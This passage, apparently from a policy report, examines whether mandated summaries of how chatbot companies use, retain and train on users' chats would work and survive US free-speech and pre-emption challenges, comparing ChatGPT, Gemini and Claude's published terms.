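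Refusals may not reveal firm preferences either. In Baviskar's experiment, a friendlier prompt nearly doubled acceptance, which suggests that many people have no strong view and choose whatever the screen makes easy or attractive. Indifference probably explains much of the inaction over training on chats. It is a less convincing explanation for people who don't know that staff may read their chats, because they can't be indifferent to a practice they haven't heard of.

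A chatbot company could test these explanations fairly cheaply by asking randomly chosen groups of new users the same plainly worded question about training, with the switch preset to on for one group, preset to off for another, and not preset for a third. If similar shares allowed training in all three groups, the answers would probably reflect what users want. If the first group mostly left training on and the second mostly left it off, the company could not claim that leaving the switch on showed meaningful consent.

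## Does disclosure change what companies do?

Even if 95% of users leave training switched on after seeing a clear summary, the summary could still protect them if it made companies change their practices. A company might do that to keep the few customers who compare terms, or because a journalist or regulator was reading. Disclosure has sometimes improved products in other industries, but in privacy it has more often changed what companies write.

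### When careful shoppers protect everyone else

Shops usually charge all their customers the same price, so people who never compare prices can benefit from those who do. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) built a theory of consumer protection on this point in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*. They argue that lawmakers should ask whether enough customers compare sellers to keep prices and terms competitive, rather than whether the typical customer is well informed. Legal scholars call the customers who compare sellers the "informed minority".

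Their example is clothes dryers. Suppose a dryer costs a shop $200 to supply and the competitive price is $400, which leaves $200 from each sale to cover fixed costs such as rent. Customers would pay up to $500. A shop with 30 customers takes in 30 × $200 = $6,000 towards its fixed costs. If it raises the price to $500, it makes $300 on each sale but loses everyone who also visits another shop. If ten of the 30 do so, the shop makes 20 × $300 = $6,000 and has gained nothing. Overcharging therefore doesn't pay if the share of customers who compare is at least

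1 − (competitive price − unit cost) / (highest price − unit cost) = 1 − 200/300 = 1/3

Surveys from the period found that at least 35% of people buying goods like dryers visited two or more shops, so the dryer market would probably have been competitive.

Supporters of truth in lending had relied on the same idea. Senator Douglas thought that lenders would behave even if just 10% of borrowers paid attention to cost. A national commission thought that between a third and a half of borrowers would need to know their rates, and that some of them would also need to shop around. Schwartz and Wilde point out that neither justified its figure.

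Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked software shoppers and found that at most two in every thousand opened the licence agreement, far fewer than a third. But the share of customers needed to deter a worse term depends on how much the seller gains from it. Suppose a chatbot company makes $10 a month from each subscriber and could make another $1 by training on their chats. Training would stop being worthwhile if more than one subscriber in eleven, about 9%, left because of it. If the company makes only $1 a month from each free user, and training would add another $1, more than half of its free users would have to leave. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that careful customers protect subscribers more easily than they protect people who pay nothing.

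The theory also assumes that sellers cannot treat careful customers differently from the rest. Schwartz and Wilde imagine a shop with 50 expert customers and 50 who can't tell a good widget from a bad one. If the shop stocks 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones, the experts want all the good ones, but the other customers take about 25 of them by chance. Some experts then go elsewhere, so the shop has to stock more good widgets, which also benefits the other customers.

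An opt-out switch removes this benefit. Users who care about training can turn it off, and the company can keep training on everyone else's chats. The company loses little data if few people use the switch, and Tao and colleagues note that only 7% of the UK chatbot users surveyed by Malki's team had done so. Business customers, who have lawyers to read contracts, mostly get their data excluded from training by default. Their bargaining therefore does little to protect someone who uploads a hospital letter to a personal account.

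Competition over terms can still start without a large group of careful readers. Schwartz and Wilde describe how American carmakers hid their warranties in fine print in the late 1950s, then began competing on warranty coverage in the 1960s. Gilo and Porat argue that strong competition over contracts, or even the threat of it, can make terms fair when consumers are uninformed. Like the carmakers, Anthropic competed on its policy in February 2026, when it promoted Claude as ad-free while OpenAI was starting to test ads in ChatGPT.

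On training, the market moved the other way. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* made training on users' data opt-in by default. This was better for users than what its main US competitors offered, and anyone comparing policies could have found it. Anthropic dropped the default in 2025, presumably because it expected the data to be worth more than the customers it would lose.

### Readers other than customers

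Regulators read terms too, and they can make a company stop. In 2024 Meta notified European users of a privacy policy change that would let it train AI on their data. The notice raised concerns at the British and Irish data protection authorities, and Meta halted its plans, according to Andrews in *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*. The following year, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the EU, with notices and an objection form. Disclosure delayed the training and probably improved how Meta let people refuse, but only because regulators had the power to act on what they read.

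A disclosure duty can also make a company find out what it does with personal data. Nixon Peabody's *Practical guidance for organizations navigating US state privacy law requirements* (2026), a law firm's guide, interprets Connecticut's July rule as requiring companies to say whether they train language models on personal data, even if they do not. It advises them to conduct an internal audit first. The lawyer who writes a company's privacy notice might not know that the customer-support team has been sending chats to an outside AI supplier. If an audit reveals this, a manager might stop it before anyone outside the company asks. This benefit is plausible but hard to measure, since companies rarely publish their audits.

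### Restaurant grades and food labels

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a disclosure that improved a product. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for display to customers, showing a restaurant's latest inspection result as a letter grade. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

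The hospital figures mattered because the scores were suspect. Many restaurants scored just above the threshold for an A, which suggests that inspectors sometimes rounded up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the admissions with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit southern California before the grades began. When it ended, illness fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The 20% reduction therefore isn't good evidence that the grades made kitchens safer. Restaurants may have become somewhat cleaner, but the higher scores could also reflect lenient inspectors.

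The evidence on food labels is better. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 labelling studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers reduced the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, so even shoppers who never looked at a label would have eaten less of both.

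These two industry figures come from only a few studies, and manufacturers also faced lawsuits and bans over trans fat for part of this period. Labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or fibre in products, probably because these are harder to change. A biscuit maker can replace one oil with another without most customers noticing, but removing a third of the calories would change the biscuit.

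AI companies might respond in the same selective way. A company that had to publish its retention period might shorten it if it had no use for old chats. It would be less likely to stop training on chats it considers valuable.

### Do Apple's labels match what apps do?

Anyone with a laboratory can detect when a food manufacturer understates trans fat. Apple's privacy labels are harder to check, and developers fill them in themselves.

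*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, about 22% of which had labels stating that they collected no data. The researchers ran the apps and recorded which computers each one contacted. Of the apps with these labels, 68.6% sent data to a known tracking domain when first opened, before the user had done anything. Apple lets developers leave some limited kinds of collection off the label, so not every mismatch is a violation, but that exception is unlikely to explain a rate this high.

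Some of the errors are unintentional. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. The developers reported too little in some places and too much in others, partly because they misunderstood Apple's definitions. Developers also build apps with ready-made code from other companies and may not know what that code collects.

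Publishing a privacy label doesn't seem to have made many developers collect less data. Balash and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, took nearly weekly snapshots of 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. Almost no apps that gained a label in that time later changed it, and most of the changes disclosed more data collection. Some developers may have removed intrusive code before filling in their first label, which the snapshots would miss.

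Researchers could not check a chatbot's data-use summary even this well, because training happens on the company's own servers.

### How privacy policies changed

The GDPR gave companies a strong reason to rewrite their privacy policies in 2018. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling and colleagues (2019) followed about 6,600 popular websites in the EU. Nearly three-quarters of those that already had a policy updated it around the time the law took effect. The average policy grew from about 2,100 words in March 2016 to about 3,600 in late May 2018.

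Regulators and journalists could learn more from the longer policies, though ordinary users had more to read. Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared 6,278 policies before and after the law. The later versions covered more practices and met more of the legal requirements. They were also more specific on average, though many companies covered new subjects only in vague terms.

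Tao and colleagues studied the same process at AI companies. They collected the 74 policy versions and 115 supplementary documents, covering 11 companies in five countries. Their software matched each sentence in a policy with the most similar sentence in the next version and marked it as added, deleted or modified. It found 3,463 edits, which two of the researchers sorted by subject. They then compared the dates of new versions with 18 product launches and regulatory actions.

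Most edits concerned what data companies collect, and many coincided with a new product. Mistral, for example, had said it did not collect private or customer data, but replaced this statement with a description of its data collection when it launched its service in December 2023. In such cases the disclosure followed the business decision, and there is no sign that it influenced that decision.

Regulatory action had a narrower and slower effect. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds and its training to its policy one month after Italy's order. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator took X to court over Grok. Competitors that were not involved mostly did not change their policies. Tao and colleagues treat this timing as correlation, but in the Italian case OpenAI also changed its product. Besides the objection form, it added a setting in April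 2023 that let users keep new chats out of training. The regulator had forced OpenAI to choose between making changes and losing the Italian market, which is much stronger pressure than a duty to publish.

The policies did not become much clearer. In 2023, 81% of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". The share fell to 75% in 2025, but the number of vague words per policy rose from about 200 to about 300 because the policies had become longer. In its European policy, OpenAI removed the "may" from a sentence beginning "we may aggregate" and later put it back. Mistral promised "best practices" for filtering personal data out of its training material, then weakened this to "good practices".

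Some companies appear to have copied policy wording from one another. Passages about users' ratings in xAI's and Alibaba's policies closely resemble an earlier one in Anthropic's. This suggests that companies don't always write their policies from scratch to describe their own practices, though borrowed wording can still be accurate, and shared terms might help people compare services.

### Three clauses that companies rewrote

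Public anger has sometimes made a company change its terms within days. The table compares three well-known cases, none involving a chatbot company.

| | Zoom, 2023 | Adobe, 2024 | WeTransfer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people feared | Training AI on video calls | Training AI on designers' work | Training AI on transferred files |
| How they noticed | A technology blog read terms that were months old | A pop-up made users accept new terms | Users read terms due to take effect in August |
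| First response | Promise not to train on calls without consent | Statement that it did not train its AI on customers' work | Statement that it did not use AI to process files |
| New wording | Ruled out training on calls and chats altogether | Ruled out training generative AI on customers' work, except images submitted to Adobe's stock library | Removed the reference to machine learning |
| Known change in practice | None, but Zoom gave up a permission it had reserved | None | None |

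Zoom revised its terms in March 2023, but the reaction came only in August, when the website Stack Diary wrote about them. Zoom added a promise about consent the next day and dropped the claimed permission later that week. The website read the terms on users' behalf and brought about changes that millions of individual users had not.

Adobe changed its terms in February 2024, but the backlash began in June, when users had to accept them in a pop-up before they could continue working. Many designers and film-makers feared that Adobe would use confidential client work for AI. Much of the wording that alarmed them was not new, and Adobe had meant it to cover tasks such as scanning for illegal material. The prominent notice got users' attention but didn't help them understand the terms. A plain statement that Adobe did not train on customers' files might have prevented the dispute.

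All three companies denied doing what their users feared. If the denials were true, the users got the wording corrected and gained firmer promises for the future, but did not stop an existing practice. These users were also unusually powerful, because many were professionals who paid for the service, had clients to answer to and could cancel.

These cases are famous partly because the companies backed down. Anthropic's 2025 change to its training default also attracted press coverage, but the company kept the new default. Companies can more easily withdraw a clause they don't need than give up data they want.

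### Connecticut's first months

Connecticut's July 2026 rule on AI training is a more direct test, but the evidence so far is limited. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* tracks changes to the policy and uses AI to summarise them, so its descriptions are less reliable than the policy itself. On 17 July, more than two weeks after the rule took effect, OpenAI's policy still had an effective date of 18 May. A new version took effect on 10 September, but the changes ConductAtlas highlights mostly concern advertising.

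OpenAI probably had little to add, because its policy already disclosed that it trained on users' content unless they opted out. Its February 2026 help page, *U.S. State Privacy Laws*, lists Connecticut with 18 other states and refers readers to the same policy for all of them.

Anthropic introduced a new privacy policy on 8 July, a week after Connecticut's deadline. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* reports that the new policy described the use of chats for training in more detail. The timing is consistent with a response to Connecticut's deadline, but ConductAtlas does not connect the two, and the policy also covered unrelated subjects such as biometric age checks. Anthropic kept the opt-out default and its exceptions.

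Both companies had disclosed their training before the rule applied, so neither is a hard test of it. The rule should have more effect on companies whose written policies left the subject out, as Amazon's did in 2025. Comparing those companies' notices from before and after July would show whether they added clear answers or a vague sentence.

The October rule on AI subscriptions leaves less of a public record. The limits it covers can change quickly as providers release new models or reorganise their prices, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026). But the notices go to individual customers and need not appear in any public policy, and no major AI company appears to have published its notice.

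### When companies disclose too much

A disclosure rule can make a product worse. Since January 2023, US food companies have had to list sesame as an allergen. Keeping every trace of sesame out of a bakery is expensive, so several bakeries and restaurant chains began adding a little sesame flour to products that had contained none, and listed it on the label. This complied with the law but left people with sesame allergies fewer things to eat.

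An AI company could do the same with a question about training. If it answers "no" and one team has trained on chats, it has deceived its customers. Answering "yes" avoids that risk but leaves the company with little reason to stop its teams from using chats. WeTransfer's clause may have been an example, since the company claimed a permission that, by its own account, it wasn't using.

Vague wording offers similar protection. A company that writes "we may use your content to improve our services" is covered whether it trains on every chat or on none. The FTC's power to punish false promises is useful, but it also encourages vague wording, because a precise statement is easier to prove false. Users of a cautious company are the most likely to suffer, because its terms look as bad as those of a company that trains on everything.

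Companies also use disclosure as a defence when customers sue. In *Calhoun v. Google*, people who used the Chrome browser without linking it to their Google accounts alleged that Google had collected their browsing data anyway. Google replied that they had consented, because its general privacy policy described the collection. A trial judge accepted this in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2024, partly because a separate notice for Chrome suggested that Google would not collect such data from these users. The court held that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading the terms would have understood what they were agreeing to.

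A prominent data-use summary would strengthen this defence for a company that described its practices accurately, even if the user had barely looked at it, but would weaken the defence for a company whose summary was more reassuring than its full policy.

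## Could a US disclosure mandate survive in court?

Companies that use disclosure as a defence can also challenge the laws that require it. In the United States, a mandatory data-use summary that stated only facts would probably survive a free-speech challenge, though such laws have been harder to defend since 2018. A requirement to grade companies or warn users would be more likely to be struck down. Congress can also override state rules.

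### Why a required statement raises a free-speech question

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. A law that requires a chatbot company to write "we train on your chats" compels speech, so a court must decide how strong a justification the government needs.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply to a disclosure law. The choice of test often decides the case. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts normally apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes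 from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, and most disclosure laws pass it.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which few people would distinguish from fees. Ohio reprimanded him partly for this omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. The Court called his interest in withholding facts about his services "minimal", because the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio did not have to show that a less restrictive rule would fail, or survey the public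 when the risk of deception was obvious.

The Supreme Court applied the same test in 2010 in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz, P. A. v. United States*. The law in that case required firms that advertised help with debts to call themselves a "debt relief agency" and mention bankruptcy. A law firm objected to the label, but the court found it accurate and noted that the firm could adjust the wording and add that its staff were lawyers. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning behind *Zauderer*, and denied that it gave governments general permission to dictate the wording of disclaimers.

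### Where the lenient test stops

Eight years later Thomas wrote the majority opinion in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a case about pregnancy centres in California. The state required licensed centres to tell patients about its free or low-cost services, including abortion, which many of the centres opposed. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Supreme Court (2018) held, five to four, that both notices were probably unconstitutional.

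The licensed centres' notice was not about their own services, and abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. The unlicensed centres' notice is a more worrying precedent for a data-use summary, because it was a factual statement about the centre itself. It failed because California had no evidence that women were mistaken about the centres, and because the requirement was burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government statement in up to 13 languages.

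A state that required a data-use summary would therefore need evidence that people lack the information. Some evidence comes from the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, in which most chatbot users did not know that they could opt out of training or that staff might read their chats. A company would point out that the sample was small and British.

The majority also wrote that it did not question factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that this would invite lawsuits because the majority had not explained how to tell permitted disclosures from forbidden ones. Later cases support his prediction. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. But Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that courts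 struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest appeals decision on technology companies' terms. A California law required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report twice a year on whether and how those terms defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report on those categories and ordered a preliminary injunction against it. The court considered such reports opinions on political questions, even when a company was only describing an existing policy.

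Both sides of a dispute over a data-use summary could quote this decision. The court said that a platform's existing terms of service "may be commercial speech", and accepted that speech communicating the terms of a transaction can qualify. But it rejected the idea that information becomes commercial merely because customers might use it to choose a service. The court reasoned that this would let a state make companies disclose their managers' political affiliations. X did not appeal over the duty to post its terms, so the court never ruled on that duty. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks that even this duty has serious constitutional defects.

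### Testing the lines of a data-use summary

The table applies these cases to lines that a legislature might require. The last column is a prediction, because no appeals court has ruled on a summary like this.

| Line | Company's likely objection | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| "Chats are used for training: yes" | The legal definition of training makes the answer misleading | Good, if the definition fits the company's practice |
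| "Kept for 30 days" | The company keeps flagged chats for longer | Good, if the company can state the exception |
| "Staff or contractors may read chats" | The line exaggerates a rare event | Good |
| "Privacy risk: high" | The grade is the government's opinion | Poor |
| "Sharing health information here may harm you" | Nobody has established how likely harm is | Poor |
| "Your data is worth $40 a year" | No agreed method produces this number | Doubtful |

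The first three lines are legally safe only if they are true. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for much longer than 30 days, so a law that required it to state a 30-day retention period without exceptions would compel a false statement.

A company could reasonably call a required dollar value for a user's data the government's theory about its business, even though a number looks factual. The value of one person's chats depends on guesses about what they add to a model. The state could argue that the APR is also a convention and that lenders must use it, but lenders calculate the APR from payments fixed in the contract.

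The state's best argument for requiring disclosure of the plain facts starts with Zauderer's advertisement, which offered a service with no fees and left out the costs. A company that offers a free chatbot makes a similar omission if its sign-up screen does not mention that it will train on the user's chats. The summary would tell the user the terms on which he gets the service, and the company could still add its own explanation.

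The company would reply that Zauderer's advertisement was misleading, but a sign-up screen that makes no claim about privacy is not. If a court agreed and limited the lenient test to misleading advertising, the state would have to satisfy *Central Hudson* and show that the summary directly advances the state's purpose. The company would then cite Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment, in which short privacy notices barely improved understanding. It could also argue that the state should publish its own comparison of chatbots, since the *NIFLA* majority suggested that California run its own information campaign.

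The state has the better argument on the plain facts, because it could publish a comparison only of facts that companies disclose, and many disclose too little. Under *Central Hudson*, much would depend on how the legislature described its aim. Comprehension tests support a law meant to inform people who look at the summary. The evidence that a summary would change what most users do is much weaker, so a law with that stated aim would be harder to defend.

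A direct limit on training might raise fewer free-speech problems than a required notice about it. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts may review a law very leniently if it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. But companies could argue that using data is protected speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs.

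### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major court test of compelled AI disclosure involves California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not require a data-use notice telling consumers how long a company will keep their chats, who may read them or how to opt out.

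xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that California was taking its property without compensation, compelling it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

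*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. If California accepted those, xAI would have trouble showing that compliance would reveal anything valuable. But the law also covers models released since 2022, including ones released before xAI could have known about the duty, which helps its claim.

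Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the property claim too abstract. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, partly because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics.

Bernal's reasoning on speech matters more for a data-use summary, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes it at length. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between AI models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence its models' output. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill and did not appear in the law.

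He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* anyway because the case was so different from one about misleading advertising. Under that test, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Evidence might still show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded too much.

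xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general told the court that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University describes its brief supporting lenient review of laws that give people accurate information about products. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI asked the judges on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and they had published no ruling by 28 November. The law remains in force.

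A ruling for California would help defenders of a data-use summary, whose case is easier than California's for two reasons. The summary describes what happens to the customer's own chats, so it is closer to the terms of a transaction than a list of datasets is. And a company can hardly call its retention period a trade secret if its help page already states it. A ruling for xAI would hurt those defenders most if the court limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. If the court ruled only that facts about datasets are too remote from any sale, a data-use summary could still be upheld.

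Neither ruling would bind courts in Connecticut, which is in the Second Circuit. That appeals court has applied the lenient test beyond misleading advertising, and in 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. But in 1996 it blocked Vermont's mandatory labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state offered little justification beyond consumers' curiosity. Connecticut could point to a stronger interest, since the sentence it requires on AI training concerns people's control over their own data.

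### Can Washington override the states?

A state rule that respects free speech can still be struck down under pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state rules expressly. Courts can also find pre-emption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal one.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and the department created one in January 2026. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and to attach conditions to some federal broadband money. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider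 a national AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

The order does not cancel any state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that Connecticut's rules violate the Constitution or conflict with an existing federal law, but no federal statute sets a competing format for chatbot data terms. The communications regulator would need authority from Congress, and its power over chatbots is doubtful. The threat of losing broadband funding could still influence a legislature without any court ruling.

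The order also called for the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement on accuracy that addresses a related issue, but neither of Connecticut's rules dictates what a chatbot answers.

Congress could pass a general override of state AI laws, but so far it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place.

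Such an override would threaten Connecticut's subscription notice more than its training statement. The notice applies only to large AI companies, so it is plainly an AI law. The training statement is part of a privacy law that also covers supermarkets, although a company could argue that a sentence about language models is an AI rule even in a privacy law. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 proposal that lapsed, would have replaced most state privacy laws. A similar federal law could instead remove the training statement and leave the subscription notice in place.

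Congress could also create a federal disclosure duty. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the FTC set disclosure rules for developers of high-impact models, including on whether they collect data from people using the model. Like the TLDR Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Whether such a law displaced Connecticut's rules would depend largely on how Congress wrote it. The Truth in Lending Act generally overrides state disclosure rules only where they are inconsistent with it. If a federal data-use law had a similar clause, Connecticut could probably keep requiring its sentence on AI training, but it could not make companies contradict the federal summary.

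## What would a workable rule require?

Congress or a state could write the rule, and either would have to decide which facts go in the disclosure box and how short the answers can be. A rule that requires only plain facts has the best chance of surviving a court challenge, but the companies' own pages show that few of those facts can be stated in one word.

### A summary for three chatbots

The summary below covers personal accounts in the United States, using what the companies had published by early December 2026. The ChatGPT column comes from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, and OpenAI's help pages. The Gemini column comes from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 29 June, and the questions and answers on the same page, last updated on 10 August. For Claude, the main sources are Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* and its *Updates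 to our Privacy Policy*, a running list whose latest entry took effect on 8 July.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to refuse | Switch in "Data controls", or a request in the privacy portal | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Switch in privacy settings |
| Retention period | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Until the user deletes the chat; training copies up to 5 years |
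| Retention after deletion | Up to 30 days | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | Up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years |
| People may read chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses chats to choose ads | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No | No ads |
| Shares chats | With suppliers | With suppliers, other Google services and connected apps | With suppliers and connected apps |
| Notice of changes | New version on the policy page | Promises clear notice if it starts using chats for ads | Summary on a web page |

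If a regulator allowed only one-word answers, four of the box's eight rows would be identical for all three products and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. All three companies train on chats by default, let users opt out, allow people to read some chats, and share chats with suppliers.

One-word answers would also hide differences in what an opt-out covers. At OpenAI and Google, opting out applies only to new chats. Anthropic states that switching training off also keeps earlier chats out of future training, though not out of training runs already in progress. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that rating an answer overrides an opt-out. If someone has turned off Google's "Keep Activity" setting and then sends feedback, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them, and can keep these for up to three years.

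"30 days" may be the most misleading answer in the table. Suppose the man who gave ChatGPT his hospital letter deletes the chat. OpenAI schedules it for deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from his account for training, which the default setting allows. The letter may also remain in his file library until he deletes it there, because ChatGPT can save files separately from chats, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

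A court can override the deletion promise too. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats for legal or security reasons.

Anthropic's pages could lead a regulator to wrongly answer "no" on human review. Anthropic tells users that by default its employees cannot read their chats, except when a user shares one as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. But it also says, in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, that a small number of staff involved in training have access to chats from users who allow training, after the company removes the link to their user ID. Training is on by default, so "no" would be wrong for everyone who doesn't turn it off.

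That default is easy to miss. Anthropic's retention page describes what happens "if you allow us" to use chats, which sounds like an opt-in. But Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the company's 2025 change as a move to opt-out.

Google's "no" on advertising is accurate but covers only Gemini. In October, Google changed its privacy policy so that data from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts could shape ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). The answer for Gemini may also change, because a Google DeepMind job advertisement points to plans for ads based on Gemini conversations (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*).

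A workable form would give each row a short answer and one line for its main exception. ChatGPT's deletion row might read: "Up to 30 days. Training copies and separately saved files may stay longer." The regulator should choose which exceptions to show based on how many people they affect. An exception that applies to people who haven't changed any settings belongs on the form, while one for court orders can go behind a link.

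The heading also needs careful wording. *Serious Notice* (Zarsky, 2022) cites a 2003 survey by Joseph Turow in which 57% of US adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a website with a "privacy policy" would not share their information. A heading such as "What we do with your chats" would therefore be safer than "Your privacy".

### Substitutes for the APR

A borrower can compare loans by one number, the APR. Data terms could have a similar measure, but every candidate simplifies comparison by leaving out some of what companies do with users' data.

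Yes-or-no rows leave out scale. A company whose staff read one chat in a million would answer "yes", and so would a company whose contractors read one in fifty.

Days of retention look more precise, but the ranking depends on which days the law counts. For a user who changes nothing, Gemini has the shortest period, at about 548 days, because ChatGPT and Claude keep saved chats until the user deletes them. For a user who deletes a chat at once, ChatGPT and Claude normally remove it within 30 days, while Google can keep a reviewed copy for 1,095. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If a service deleted 99% of chats after 30 days and kept the other 1% for three years because staff had reviewed them, its average would be

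0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 1,095 ≈ 41 days

The service would not keep any chat for exactly 41 days, and users could not tell from that number that there is a small chance their chat will be kept for three years.

A letter grade could cover every row, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Suppose one service trains on chats and deletes them after a month, and a regulator scores it 0 out of 10 for training and 9 for retention. Another service never trains on chats but keeps them for five years, so it scores 10 for training and 1 for retention. If training counts for 70% of the grade and retention for 30%, the second service wins by 7.3 to 2.7. If the weights are swapped, the first wins by 6.3 to 3.7. A novelist with an unpublished manuscript would want training to count for more than someone asking about an abortion would.

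Grades may also become less informative over time. Zarsky expects companies with poor grades to appeal, and graders to become more generous as a result. The risk grows as customers pay more attention to the grades, because companies then have more to gain from an appeal.

The DASHBOARD Act, a lapsed bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2019, would have required online services with more than 100 million monthly users to tell each user, at least every 90 days, what types of data they collected about the user and what that data was worth to the service. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would have developed methods for calculating the value.

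A dollar figure looks the most like an APR, but it depends largely on the method used to calculate it. A chatbot company with $2 billion in advertising revenue and 50 million users could report $40 per user. It could instead estimate how much it would lose without one person's chats and honestly report almost nothing, since no single person's chats make much difference to a model. A survey asking people how much they would accept for their chats might give a figure in the hundreds of dollars.

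None of these figures measures harm. The hospital letter might be worth less than a cent to the company, but the man could lose his job if it reached his employer.

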